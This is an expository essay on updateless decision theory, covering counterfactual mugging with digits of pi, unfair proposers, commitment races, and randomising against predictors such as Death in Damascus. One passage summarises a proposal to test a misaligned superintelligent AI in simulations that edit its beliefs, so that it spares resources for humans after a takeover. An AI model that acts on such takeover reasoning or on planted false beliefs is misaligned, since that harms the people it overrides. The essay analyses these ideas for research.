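A commenter objected that the distinction doesn't matter, because any agent offered the chance to become a payer before learning the coin's outcome should accept. The commenter added that studying a reflectively inconsistent theory was a waste of time, since an AI wouldn't keep one for long. Demski answered that reflective consistency might be incompatible with logical uncertainty, in which case researchers might have to give it up and look for other ways to get what they wanted from it. He was rejecting the assumption that the successor argument uses to infer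 what an AI should do from what successor it should write.

### What a bad prior costs

Some objections to keeping a prior misrepresent what it requires. In a passage that Demski quotes in a reply, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines someone whose prior is that she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus, but who has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. Choosing by her prior doesn't require her to eat the avocado, because the best *policy* by that prior is to taste both and eat whichever she likes more. As with Dai's urn, keeping the prior causes trouble only when what she does after one observation affects how well she does after another.

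Demski gives two such cases in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Suppose an updateless agent pays Omega $100 because its coin landed tails. A week later Omega asks for another $100 for the same coin toss and says it will do this every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 for every week in which she would have paid on tails. If her utility increases in proportion to money, she has the same reason to pay every time as she had the first time. After a hundred weeks, she has given up $10,000 for the sake of a world in which the coin landed heads. Demski expects readers to feel even less comfortable if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

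In his other case, the agent's prior gave her a 50 percent chance of being born in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they richly reward anyone whose policy is to update everywhere outside Lizard World. The agent has lived on Earth for years when she meets Omega. Under her prior, a policy of paying Omega is worth half of $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth half of the lizards' reward. If that reward is larger than $4,950, she refuses, no matter how much evidence she has that she lives on Earth.

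Lizard World resembles No-mega, the being who rewards people for refusing Omega. One could again reply that such possibilities cancel out, but Demski argues that nobody has shown that they do. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world she is in, and such a prior gives some weight to many strange worlds. People who say that an updateless agent pays Omega assume that none of these worlds contains a large enough incentive to refuse.

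A fixed prior can also bring agents into conflict. Suppose two drivers are heading straight for each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. Both get 0 if they both swerve, and each loses 10 if neither does. Going straight has the higher expected value for a driver who is more than 90 percent sure that the other will swerve. She could plan to swerve if she learned that the other had committed to going straight, but a driver who predicted this plan would make that commitment. If she thinks that most drivers give way to a firm commitment, the best policy from her prior may be to go straight whatever she learns. If two drivers with this prior both follow that policy, they crash, even if each can see what the other has decided.

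The same reasoning gives an agent a motive to commit before she has thought much, because thinking about her opponent might persuade her to give way. Macé, Clifton and Kollin call such contests commitment races. A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026) describes an arrangement in which agents use what they know to decide whether to sign a shared contract. The contract, itself an agent, then chooses a policy for all of them without updating. This could help the drivers coordinate, but only if they are willing to find out enough about each other before they commit.

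### Revising the prior

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider an agent who commits to a policy and then thinks of a possibility that had never occurred to her. If she had thought of it earlier, she would have made a different commitment. They propose that she revise her prior to include the new possibility and use the revised prior to judge her policy again. She still doesn't update in the ordinary way on facts she had already considered possible.

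Someone suggested that the agent could instead include a catch-all hypothesis from the start that all her specific hypotheses are wrong. In the discussion under *Open-minded updatelessness*, one of its authors agreed that this could prevent some bad commitments. But once the agent has a specific new hypothesis, she must still decide whether to judge her commitment from the viewpoint of her less aware self. In a comment on *In defense of open-minded UDT*, one of the same authors later added that an agent might also revise her prior after reflecting philosophically on how to set one.

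In this original form, the proposal doesn't excuse an agent from paying Omega. She always knew that the digit might be even, so calculating it doesn't reveal a new possibility to her. The proposal also doesn't help two drivers who had both considered that the other might go straight but thought it unlikely.

In his 2024 defence, Demski goes further and considers a condition called *Eventual Learning*. Under it, an agent at time *t* is updateless relative to a prior that includes everything she had observed by some earlier time, and that earlier time must keep moving forward without limit as *t* increases. For example, an agent might update on each fact a year after she learns it. If Omega came every week about the same coin toss, she would pay a total of $5,200 over a year and then stop. She would have received $520,000 if the coin had landed heads. If Omega tossed a new coin each week, she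 would keep paying, because she would not yet have updated on the latest toss.

Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. He imagines an opponent who objects that an updateless agent departs from what looks best now only when she has a good reason, and that Eventual Learning makes her ignore that reason. An agent who will stop paying after a year would want to change herself into one who never stops. Demski replies that a reason according to the prior isn't necessarily a good reason. People who set up a decision problem assume that its prior describes the situation correctly, but a real agent starts with a prior that may be full of nonsense.

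Demski supports this with a case in which an AI's designers want it to use the human prior but have narrowed that prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. They would want the AI to find out which candidate is right, not to give each one half the weight forever. Demski thinks people are in a similar position because they are still working out which prior they endorse. The comparison is persuasive about uncertainty over which prior to use. It less clearly covers a coin or a digit of pi, where the agent may be satisfied with her original odds and has only learned the answer.

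Another idea, which Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor, is to have the possible worlds bargain over the agent's policy instead of adding up their expected utilities. In Demski's toy example, Omega will come five times with the same coin, and the agent starts with $500. She chooses how often to pay by maximizing the product of her final wealth in the two worlds. Paying twice leaves her with $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails, a product of 6,150,000. Paying three times gives 6,100,000, and paying all five times gives zero because it leaves her with nothing on tails. An agent who added the two amounts would pay five times. But Demski admits that the tails world gets nothing in return for its payments, so it has no reason to agree to this bargain unless it is part of a larger one.

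In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy thinks an agent should keep judging from its prior about physics but should learn about logic. Such an agent would pay Omega after a coin toss but refuse after calculating a digit. It would not have to care about impossible arithmetic, but it would still have a reason to write a successor that pays.

### Can an updateless agent trust itself?

In his 2024 post, Demski could also reply to the imaginary opponent that nobody had proved that an updateless agent would want to stay updateless. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some proofs of this kind. They say that a property *tiles* if an agent that has it isn't motivated to change it.

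Demski and colleagues' result for UDT1.1 assumes that the value of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every policy that involves modifying itself, the agent can then find another that behaves the same way without the modification, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself. An Omega that operates on the agent's program may violate this assumption. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying for another reason. UDT1.1 chooses everything in one calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. UDT1 does make separate decisions, but their theorem for it needs stronger assumptions. One is that the agent can estimate how good its best action will be before it knows which action that is.

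These theorems don't yet support the successor argument for digits of pi, because they don't cover agents who learn by calculating. Demski and colleagues call the early prior of such an agent "terrible" and want the prior to do less damage when better information arrives. They illustrate this with another mugging, in which Omega's coin is biased and every bias is equally likely. Omega first lets the agent watch several tosses. It then tosses the coin once more, asks her for $10 on heads, and considers giving her $100 on tails.

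In one version, Omega asks what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same practice tosses. She should pay if the probability of heads, given those tosses, is below 10/11. After nine heads in nine tosses, the probability is exactly 10/11, so she should refuse if a tenth toss is also heads. In the other version, the chance of a reward on tails is the total probability that she would pay, over every sequence of practice tosses she might have seen. Refusing after ten heads would now lower her chance of a reward after other sequences too, so she should pay whatever she has seen. UDT1.1 gives the right answer in both versions, because it takes account of the practice tosses if and only if Omega does.

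Demski and colleagues want calculations to work the same way, so that an agent with a bad logical prior behaves as if she had updated whenever that benefits her. This requires defining what counts as an observation when an agent has only thought for longer. They propose using her entire set of beliefs, but a statement that lists all the prices of a logical inductor is far longer than any statement the inductor has priced so far. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has suggested extra rules for pricing such long statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that these rules, with a few others, would let UDT1 work for agents who learn by calculating.

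## Who chose the coin

An agent with the right odds on the digits of pi can still lose money every time someone asks her about one, if the asker chooses which digit. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* pointed this out to Vladimir Nesov, who had replaced the coin in his thought experiment with the 10,000th digit. If Omega knows the digit beforehand, it can reliably extract money by finding a position with an even digit before it asks for $100.

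About half the digits of pi are even, so the search takes two tries on average. Nesov did something similar when he moved on to position 10,001, but only because his second example needed an odd digit.

Nesov replied that Omega is only carrying out the thought experiment, not trying to win. Omega's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit, just as it didn't depend on the coin in the original.

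The whole case for paying depends on the stipulation that Omega would also have come to the agent if the digit had been odd. Only then is a policy of paying worth $4,950. If Omega comes only when the digit is even, an agent who pays loses $100 at every meeting, while one who refuses loses nothing, no matter how sensible their odds on the digits were.

Omega's honesty isn't enough to rule this out. In another LessWrong thread about logical coins, someone said they knew Omega doesn't lie but wouldn't trust it to be fair. Suppose Omega secretly tosses physical coins until one lands tails, then tells the agent that it would have rewarded her if that coin had landed heads. This is a lie, because after heads it would have ignored the result and tossed again. Suppose instead that it searches for an even digit, finds one at position 10,000, and says it would have rewarded her if that digit had been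 odd. Whether this is a lie depends on what Omega holds fixed when it imagines the digit being odd. If it lets its search run again, it would have ended up at another position, so the claim is false. If it holds its choice of position fixed, its program may well contain an instruction to pay her, and it could make the claim sincerely while knowing that it will never have to pay.

### What a toss does that a digit doesn't

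In the discussion under *should logical probabilities be updateless too*, one commenter argued that with a logical coin we can't ignore how Omega's own program works. A quantum toss *screens off* Omega's influence. Once the agent knows that a fair toss decided the matter, learning what Omega wanted tells her nothing more about the result. If the coin is a logical one that depends on whether a digit is even, she can keep her even odds only if Omega didn't care how the digit turned out. If Omega wanted her money and had time to search, the digit is almost certainly even.

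Someone replied by describing an agent who cares about only one world, where the world's program hardcodes Omega to use the millionth digit of pi, so Omega has no choice to make. The first commenter asked where that program came from. If a second Omega wrote it, the same doubt applies to the second Omega. If the program is just the laws of physics, the digit is as good as an ordinary coin toss, but counterfactual mugging is a very poor model of typical laws of physics.

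I think this answer is right about any offer an agent is likely to receive, because somebody will have picked the question. But an agent who somehow knew that nobody had picked the digit would still have to decide whether to care about arithmetic she has found to be impossible.

Another objection was that quantum physics has nothing to do with decision theory, since agents with limited computing power in a deterministic universe would also see what looks like random noise. The commenter accepted this. A quantum coin toss is a simple way to *prove* to the agent that Omega didn't influence the result to make her lose, and cryptography might provide an equivalent guarantee in a deterministic universe.

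### Making a digit fair

The same commenter suggested that Omega could toss a coin to decide whether odd or even is the losing side. Suppose the millionth digit is even and Omega has known this for years. If the coin picks even as the losing side, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it picks odd, Omega gives her $10,000, provided she would have paid. Paying is worth $4,950 on average, whatever the digit is and whoever picked it.

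This repair works because the physical coin supplies all the randomness. The odds would be the same if Omega used the number 0, as in Wei Dai's challenge to Nesov. Omega can imagine the toss landing the other way, so it doesn't have to imagine different mathematics. But the agent has to know that Omega tossed the coin only once.

A second repair is to pick the question by a rule that has nothing to do with the answer. Someone in the thread, playing Omega, offered a reward if the 10<sup>10</sup>th digit of pi was 0, 2 or 5. He had chosen those numbers because people have ten fingers. To decide between "reward" and "punishment", he had searched both words for the second, fifth or tenth letter of the alphabet, and the first he found was the "e" in "reward". The first commenter answered that if he could verify this story, and there was no other reason for the choice, he would treat the event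 as random with probability 0.3, even for the tenth digit, which many people know by heart. Since nobody could exploit such a set-up to keep taking his money, he was willing to keep paying in the mugging even when the answer looked as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

The tenth digit of pi is a good test of this rule. The tenth digit after the decimal point is 5, which earns the reward. If we count the leading 3 as the first digit, the tenth is 3, which doesn't. Both ways of counting are natural, so a proposer who knows pi could pick the one he prefers and give the same explanation about fingers. Suppose he has *m* equally plausible rules for an odd-or-even game, each with an independent one-half chance of making the agent lose, and he picks one that makes her lose if he can. She then wins with probability 1/2<sup>*m*</sup>. If he asks for $100 and offers only $200, paying gains her $50 on average when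 he has one rule, but loses her $25 on average when he has two. At Nesov's stakes, he needs seven rules to make paying a bad policy.

So the rule has to leave very little freedom. In the thread, the pretend Omega also proposed running whichever logical mugging has the shortest description in Python. That comes closer, although he still picked the programming language. Designers of cryptographic algorithms face the same suspicion. The constants in SHA-512 come from the cube roots of the first eighty primes, which makes it harder to believe that the designers picked them to create a hidden weakness.

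Omega could also commit to the bet before it calculates the digit. The person in the thread who doubted Omega's fairness said they would accept a digit that Omega hadn't worked out when it decided to make the bet, as long as Omega also gave odd and even equal odds. Omega's honesty helps here, because it can say "I hadn't looked at this digit when I made the offer" only if that is true. The same statement from a stranger is much weaker evidence, because he may have looked up the digit an hour ago.

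Some cryptographic schemes don't rely on trust. In a standard one, Omega picks a number between 1 and a million, adds random padding, and sends the agent only the hash of the result. She then names a number of her own. Omega reveals its number and the padding, she checks them against the hash, and they use the digit at the position given by the sum of the two numbers, subtracting a million if the sum exceeds a million. Neither of them can control the position without knowing the other's number in advance. But Omega is very good at predicting people. If it can foresee the number she will name, it can choose its own to get the position it wants, so she needs to pick hers in a way that Omega can't predict.

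### Why this question?

An agent who can't check how Omega chose the digit can still assign probabilities to the possible methods. One forum commenter discussed an Omega that calculates a tower of five 2s (2^2^2^2^2) and acts on the result. The commenter preferred to ask why Omega used this number, rather than what would have happened if the tower had come to a different number. The agent then needs a prior over the questions Omega might have put to her.

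Such a prior needn't give even odds. The commenter noted that if Omega likes towers of powers, their first digits should follow Benford's law, on which a first digit of *d* has probability log<sub>10</sub>(1 + 1/*d*). Low digits are more common, and the first digit is odd about 61 percent of the time. Suppose Omega makes odd the losing side, with $100 to pay on a loss and $150 to receive on a win. A policy of paying is then worth $25 on average at even odds, but loses about $2 at Benford's odds. Omega gains this advantage without having to search for a suitable number. If Omega might instead have chosen a digit of pi, the agent has to give some weight to even odds as well.

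The approach also lets an agent who pays after calculating that a digit is even explain herself without giving any weight to impossible arithmetic. Which question Omega asks is an ordinary fact about the world that could have been different, and she is weighing the other questions Omega might have asked, some of which have odd answers. This is close to Nesov's suggestion of treating the position as the random event, except that she no longer assumes Omega picked the position fairly.

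### How much suspicion paying can survive

None of these commenters put a number on the risk of an unfair proposer, but a small model does. A *selector* is a proposer who already knows the relevant facts and picks as the coin one whose outcome suits him. Suppose that, before she hears the digit, the agent thinks the proposer is a selector with probability *s* and otherwise fair. At Nesov's stakes, a policy of paying has these results:

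| Proposer and digit | Probability | Result of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, odd digit | (1 − *s*)/2 | +$10,000 |
| Fair, even digit | (1 − *s*)/2 | −$100 |
| Selector, even digit | *s* | −$100 |

The total is (1 − *s*) × 4,950 − 100*s*. Refusing is worth 0, so paying is the better policy as long as *s* is below about 0.98. An agent can be nearly certain that the proposer is cheating her and still do well to pay, because she gains so much from a fair one.

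With smaller rewards, she can tolerate only smaller values of *s*. For a reward of *R* dollars and a payment of $100, the break-even value of *s* is (*R* − 100)/(*R* + 100).

| Reward | Value of paying a fair proposer | Break-even *s* |
|---|---|---|
| $150 | $25 | 0.20 |
| $200 | $50 | 0.33 |
| $1,000 | $450 | 0.82 |
| $10,000 | $4,950 | 0.98 |

The larger the promised reward, the more the agent should suspect a selector, so *s* should rise with *R*. A selector never has to pay out, so promising $1 million costs him no more than promising $200, whereas a fair proposer has to find the money half the time. At $1 million, paying is worthwhile if at least one proposer in 5,000 is fair, but perhaps far fewer than that really give away such sums. A big enough promise therefore doesn't make every proposer worth paying. Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward for a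 small payment, works on people who don't become more suspicious as the promise grows.

Calculating the digit doesn't help her either. In a straight bet, the algorithm from *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* is safe from selectors because it calculates the digit and declines if it would lose. In the mugging, Omega has already told her that the digit is even, which is true whether or not he is a selector, so she has to find out how he chose the digit.

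### Learning about the proposer

Past games are one source of evidence. Suppose the same proposer returns repeatedly with a new digit, offering $200 against $100 each time, and the agent starts with *s* = 0.1. A fair proposer's digits are independent of one another, and he announces each one whether or not the agent would have paid, whereas a selector always brings a losing digit.

If the first *k* digits have all been losing ones, the value of a policy of paying in the next round is the sum of two terms. A fair proposer had a prior probability of 0.9 and would produce *k* straight losses with probability 1/2<sup>*k*</sup>. Paying him is worth $50, so the first term is 0.9 × $50/2<sup>*k*</sup>, or $45/2<sup>*k*</sup>. The selector had a prior probability of 0.1, was sure to produce those losses, and will certainly take another $100, so the second term is −0.1 × $100, or −$10.

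| Losses so far | From a fair proposer | From a selector | Value of paying next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $45 | −$10 | +$35 |
| 1 | $22.50 | −$10 | +$12.50 |
| 2 | $11.25 | −$10 | +$1.25 |
| 3 | $5.625 | −$10 | −$4.375 |

Her best policy is to pay in the first three rounds, then refuse if she has lost all three. If a winning digit turns up, the proposer can't be a selector of this kind, so she pays from then on. Over ten rounds, this policy has an expected value of about $409 under the prior, compared with $350 for always paying. With a reward of $10,000, she would refuse only after nine straight losses.

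An agent who updated only on the earlier rounds would behave in the same way. She would put the probability *s* that the proposer is a selector at 0.31 after two losses, which is below the break-even value of one third, and at 0.47 after three. When the proposer asks for money the third time, she has seen three losing digits, but she should still use 0.31, because the $50 for a fair proposer already accounts for both ways the current digit could have turned out. If she raised *s* to 0.47, she would be updating on the digit that her policy is supposed to ignore. An updateless agent can therefore become suspicious of a proposer and stop paying him without ever reasoning that she should refuse because the current digit is even.

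The calculation assumes that a fair predictor keeps the earlier rounds fixed. When a winning digit comes up after three losses, he asks whether she would have paid if the same three losses had been followed by a losing digit. Suppose he instead imagines four losses in a row whenever he decides on a reward in the fourth round, whatever happened in the first three. Her willingness to pay after three losses then affects her reward after every possible history. Under her prior, that willingness brings 0.9 × 0.5 × 200 = $90 in expected rewards and costs only about $16 in expected payments, so she should keep paying. As in the mugging with practice tosses, what she should learn from the past depends on whether the predictor's imagined case has the same past.

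Demski's example of an Omega who asks for money every week over a single coin toss also leads to a different conclusion. That Omega reports the same result each time, so the hundredth request provides no more evidence about its fairness than the first did. Here each round has its own digit, and a fair proposer would soon have brought a winning one.

A cleverer selector could exploit the agent's relief after a win by bringing a winning digit in the first round, paying her $200, and bringing losing digits from then on. Because her prior gave no probability to such a selector, the win makes her certain that he is fair, and she pays every time. He recovers his $200 after two more rounds. If she had given this kind of selector even a 1 percent chance, taken from the fair selector's probability, she would stop paying after a win followed by five losses, limiting his gain to $300. An updateless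 agent particularly needs to consider such selectors in advance, because she can't rely on noticing later that her prior was silly.

### When paying brings the selectors

In the model so far, *s* is a fact about the world that the agent can't change. But if others can predict her, or merely hear about her, *s* may depend on her policy, because nobody gains by picking losing digits for someone who never pays.

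Suppose nine fair proposers visit her each year whether or not she pays, each offering a $200 reward. Paying them is worth $450 a year. Each selector who visits costs a payer $100, so she can tolerate four selectors a year but not five. If refusers typically meet one selector a year, she might take *s* to be 0.1 and expect to make $350 by paying. But if her reputation then attracts five more, she loses $150. She should have estimated *s* from the number of selectors who visit *payers*. There is no obvious reason for that number to stop at four, since a selector can earn $100 by looking up a digit.

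An updateless agent can take account of this, because she judges a policy by everything that depends on it, including who approaches her. As with blackmailers, she shouldn't pay selectors who come because she is willing to pay. If selectors approach everyone because they lose nothing by asking, refusing still saves her $100 each time but won't keep them away.

She can also treat proposers differently. Suppose six of the nine fair proposers can prove that they chose the digit fairly, for example by tossing a coin in front of her to pick the losing side. If she pays only those six, she makes $300 a year and gives selectors no reason to come. Paying everyone would be better only if it attracted at most one selector. The three honest proposers who can't prove anything lose her business through no fault of their own.

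Other decision theories can be exploited too. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) construct a single choice in which an agent who follows causal decision theory voluntarily takes an option that loses money on average. They then extend it into a series of choices that amounts to a Dutch book. Anyone who knows an agent's policy and can arrange the choices it will face can try to exploit it. Under updateless decision theory, the agent should at least consider this beforehand, though she still has to estimate how many such people there are.

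### A bargain over who wins

In Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, a staple maximiser asks for control of the universe after Omega uses a digit of pi to give control to a paperclip maximiser. Omega chose which digit to use, and may have favoured one of the two. Even if it did, an agreement that the winner hands control to the loser benefits the paperclip maximiser from the prior, unless the odds were more than ten billion to one that Omega would let it win.

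A 2025 post, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, uses a similar idea to argue that a powerful AI which doesn't share human values might still spare some resources for humans. Here the coin is the set of mathematical and logical facts that determine who ends up ruling the universe. If aligning a superintelligent AI is very hard, for example, misaligned AIs will rule. The post describes a civilisation that simulates beings and edits their thoughts so that they think false mathematics is proven and believe they have absolute power. The civilisation gives resources in the real world to those who treat weaker agents kindly. An AI that has apparently proved that humans always lose would then have to consider that it might be in such a test. An earlier sketch by the same writer describes a more direct trade, in which humans and the AI would make an agreement before either knew who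 would win and check by simulation that the other side would have kept it.

The coin here is the question of who wins, so nobody searched through many facts to find it. But it may be unfairly chosen, because the people who propose the bargain are the ones who expect to lose. When a commenter objected that a civilisation without an alignment problem would have no reason to run these tests, the author replied that any side in a conflict that feared losing completely might run them. That answers the objection, but it also gives the AI a reason to be suspicious. If weak parties are the ones who offer such deals, an offer is evidence that the coin favours the AI and that the AI will be giving rather than receiving.

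The small size of the request may make up for this. In the post's proposal, the AI gives up only 0.0000001 percent of the universe, or one part in a billion. If humans would give it a thousandth of the universe if they won, and it values resources in proportion to their quantity, the deal is worth making as long as it originally thought humans had more than about a one-in-a-million chance of winning.

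The harder problem is that humans aren't the only party who could make this offer. A commenter asked how an AI that doubts even logic could know who is running the simulations or whether they care about humans, octopuses or unbroken rocks. The author answered that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents, because the universe has room for them. The commenter replied that there isn't enough room if "agent" and "existing" can mean anything, and that nobody knows how to assign probabilities to beings from a world with different logic. The commenter thought such trades were worth trying eventually but saw a decent chance that they wouldn't work at all. The author conceded that even the logical version of counterfactual mugging isn't guaranteed to work.

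## Choosing a random signal of one's own against a predictor

An agent who doesn't trust a stranger's coin can use her own. She may need one even when nobody has offered her a bet, because another party may gain by predicting what she will do.

An updateless agent can randomise by choosing a signal to watch and making its action depend on it. UDT1.1, Wei Dai's corrected version of the theory, picks a map from inputs to outputs, which always gives the same output for the same input. Game theorists call such a policy *deterministic*, as opposed to a *mixed* policy, which leaves the action to chance. But a deterministic policy can still respond to a random event that the agent observes. For example, "Go left if the Geiger counter clicks in the next minute, and otherwise go right" is a map from inputs to outputs. The chance is in the world, and the agent's prior already covers it.

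A coin she tosses in her head fits the same description. If the predictor can work out how it lands, the toss is just part of the computation that leads to her action, and she might as well choose a fixed action. If the predictor can't, the result is another observation and belongs among her inputs.

### A guessing game

Suppose an agent chooses left or right while a predictor in another room writes down a guess. She wins 1 if the guess is wrong and nothing if it is right. The predictor knows her policy.

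| What her action depends on | Expected winnings |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fixed action) | 0 |
| A fair signal that the predictor can't compute | 1/2 |
| A fair signal that the predictor can compute with probability *q* | (1 − *q*)/2 |

In the last row, the predictor knows the signal with probability *q*. It always guesses correctly when it knows the signal, and is wrong half the time when it doesn't. No signal can guarantee her more than 1/2, because the predictor can always guess by tossing a coin.

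The table does not include her own ignorance of the signal. She may think a digit of pi is equally likely to be odd or even, but if the predictor has a 90 percent chance of computing the digit, she wins one game in twenty. The predictor's computer may be able to predict a signal that is pseudorandom for hers. Her prior therefore has to cover the signal and the predictor's guess jointly. If she treats them as independent, she calculates a 1/2 chance of winning with every fair signal and has no reason to prefer a radioactive atom to a digit of pi.

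She can also combine two signals, for example by going left if they agree and right if they differ. If both are fair and independent, the predictor has to know both to do better than chance. If *q* = 0.9 for each and computing one doesn't help with computing the other, the predictor knows both with probability 0.81, and her chance of winning rises from 0.05 to 0.095. Using two digits of pi would help her little, since a computer that can find one can probably find the other.

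In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) describes a version with money. Omega puts −$1 in the box it predicts the agent will pick and $3 in the other. A causal decision theorist treats the contents as already settled, so her expected values for the two boxes add up to $2, and at least one box seems worth $1 or more. She therefore keeps playing and loses $1 every round.

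Casper calls the game impossible to win, but a fair signal that Omega couldn't compute would earn a player an average of $1 a round. If Omega can compute the signal with probability *q*, she averages 1 − 2*q* dollars, so she should play when *q* is below one half. But a causal decision theorist has no reason to use such a signal and wouldn't pay anything for it, because she calculates that it is worth exactly $1, which is never more than the better box is worth.

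### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper popularised a guessing game against Death in 1978. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) adds a small cost to it. A woman in Damascus meets Death, who tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death predicted yesterday where she would be, and his predictions are never wrong. He has to go to the predicted city whatever she does. If they end up in different cities, she survives, which she values at $1,000.

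| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999 | −$1 |

An evidential decision theorist expects to die in either city, so she stays and saves the dollar. A functional decision theorist also stays, because if her reasoning led her to Aleppo, Death would have predicted that and would be waiting there.

A causal decision theorist can't settle on either city. If she is 90 percent sure that she will stay, she is also 90 percent sure that Death is in Damascus, so she values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. But as she becomes more inclined to flee, she comes to expect Death in Aleppo, and staying looks better again. On the philosopher James Joyce's account, she revises her beliefs until she is indifferent. If she will stay with probability *s*, staying is worth 1,000(1 − *s*) and fleeing is worth 1,000*s* − 1. The two are equal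 when *s* = 0.5005.

Causal decision theorists disagree about what she should do at that point. Joyce permits either act, while Frank Arntzenius thinks the theory only settles what she should believe. Levinstein and Soares let her toss a mental coin with these odds. They call the coin pseudo-random because she can find no pattern in it beyond its frequency of heads, but Death, as a perfect predictor, can still predict it. She therefore flees almost half the time, at an average cost of about 50¢, and dies anyway. In Yudkowsky and Soares' version, fleeing costs $1,000. They say the causal decision theorist reasons as if Death could predict everything except this final decision.

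In 2014, Arif Ahmed changed the case so that fleeing is free and a merchant offers the woman an indeterministic coin for $1. Death knows whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. She dies if she doesn't buy it, but if she buys it and lets it choose the city, she has an even chance of survival, worth $499 after the fee.

A causal decision theorist still refuses. Let *d* be the probability that Death is in Damascus. Staying is worth 1,000(1 − *d*) and fleeing is worth 1,000*d*. These add up to $1,000, so one of them is worth at least $500 whatever *d* is, and the coin is worth only $499. The average results look like this:

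| Theory | Death can predict every coin, fleeing costs $1 | A coin Death can't predict costs $1, fleeing is free |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Stay: $0 | Buy the coin: $499 |
| Functional | Stay: $0 | Buy the coin: $499 |
| Causal, with Joyce's method | Toss a mental coin: −50¢ | Refuse the coin: $0 |

The causal decision theorist calculates that refusing the coin is worth at least $500, although she knows that everyone who refuses it dies. An updateless agent would compare policies from the prior and buy the coin. She should pay up to $500 for it, or up to $500(1 − *q*) if Death can predict the result with probability *q*. A coin that Death could predict 99% of the time would still be worth $5.

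Levinstein and Soares explain the functional decision theorist's choice with an appointment book, in which Death finds either the name of a city or a note that she will randomise. The entry depends on how she decides, even though someone wrote it beforehand. They concede that some other version of causal decision theory might buy the coin, so they also offer a case without a coin. In this case, the woman can also climb Mount Olympus, where she gets $500 if Death meets her and loses $1 if he doesn't. Wherever Death is, she would do better in either city than on the mountain, so no standard causal decision theorist climbs. But Death will be wherever she goes, so climbing earns her $500 and going to a city earns her nothing.

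In the undergraduate dissertation *On Dicing with Death*, Lu defends refusing Ahmed's coin. The woman has no reason to pay a merchant for it if she can toss a penny of her own or turn herself into a chance device by deliberating. This holds only if Death can't predict the free device, and Levinstein and Soares assume that he can.

Lu also doubts that anyone could have Death's powers. Statistics about the woman's past wouldn't help Death much with an encounter she has never had. Simulating her thoughts would take him only to the point where both cities look equally good, after which her choice would seem random even to her. But if a deterministic process in her brain breaks the tie, a detailed enough simulation will break it the same way, even though the choice seems random to her.

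In the other argument, Lu compares two goalkeepers who each save 99 percent of penalties. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the shot at the last instant but leaves a small scar. One goalkeeper watches the kicker's face and muscles. The other makes his prediction when the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu would use the gadget only against the goalkeeper who watches, because it can't affect a prediction the other has already made. On this view, people want Ahmed's coin because they imagine Death is still watching.

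The timing matters to a causal decision theorist, but it doesn't improve the kicker's results. If the goalkeeper with closed eyes can't foresee the gadget's effect, kickers who refuse it score once in a hundred attempts and those who use it score half the time. Lu admits that causal decision theorists do badly in Ahmed's problem but blames the situation, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers have a better excuse, because taking both boxes yields more whatever the predictor has done. The kicker has no such option, since the better direction depends on which way the goalkeeper dives.

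### One draw or several

A predictor may run an agent's policy several times, and the world may contain copies of the agent. In either case, it matters whether every run uses the same random draw. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, use a mathematical framework in which tossing a coin twice differs from tossing it once and copying the result. They call a process deterministic if running it and copying the output is equivalent to copying the input and running the process on each copy.

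Diffractor gave a simple example. An environment queries a policy for its action twice and gives a reward of 1 if the two actions match. An agent that draws a fresh fair signal for each action gets 1/2 on average. An agent that draws once and uses the result for both actions gets 1, as does one that always takes the same action.

In this game the agent could avoid randomising. But suppose she succeeds only if two copies of her choose the same side and a predictor fails to guess which one. She then needs a random signal that both copies share.

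| Policy | Copies must match | Copies must match and the predictor must be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed action | 1 | 0 |
| A fresh private draw for each copy | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| One private draw for both copies | 1 | 1/2 |

The copies could share a record of one atomic decay, as long as they hide it from the predictor. Dai's numbered copies needed to choose differently from each other, and they used their numbers as the signal.

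Diffractor ran into this problem while trying to design an updateless version of AIXI, the idealised learning agent. Wyeth and Hutter explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AIXI assumes it interacts with its environment from outside, like someone playing a video game. That assumption fails if the environment contains a predictor of the agent. Diffractor therefore let environments consult an *oracle*, an imaginary device that reports what the agent's policy would do after any series of observations.

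Choosing a policy can then be described as a game with one player for each possible series of observations, where all players have the same utility function. The best deterministic policy is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning no player can improve the result by changing only its own action. A poor policy can be an equilibrium too. For example, if everyone is hunting rabbits, nobody gains by going after a stag alone, although they would all eat better if they hunted it together.

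In standard game theory, a player with two equally good actions loses nothing by randomising between them. But Diffractor's oracle drew a fresh action every time an environment consulted it, so randomising in the matching game halved the reward. The set-up therefore no longer fitted the equilibrium theory that Diffractor wanted to use.

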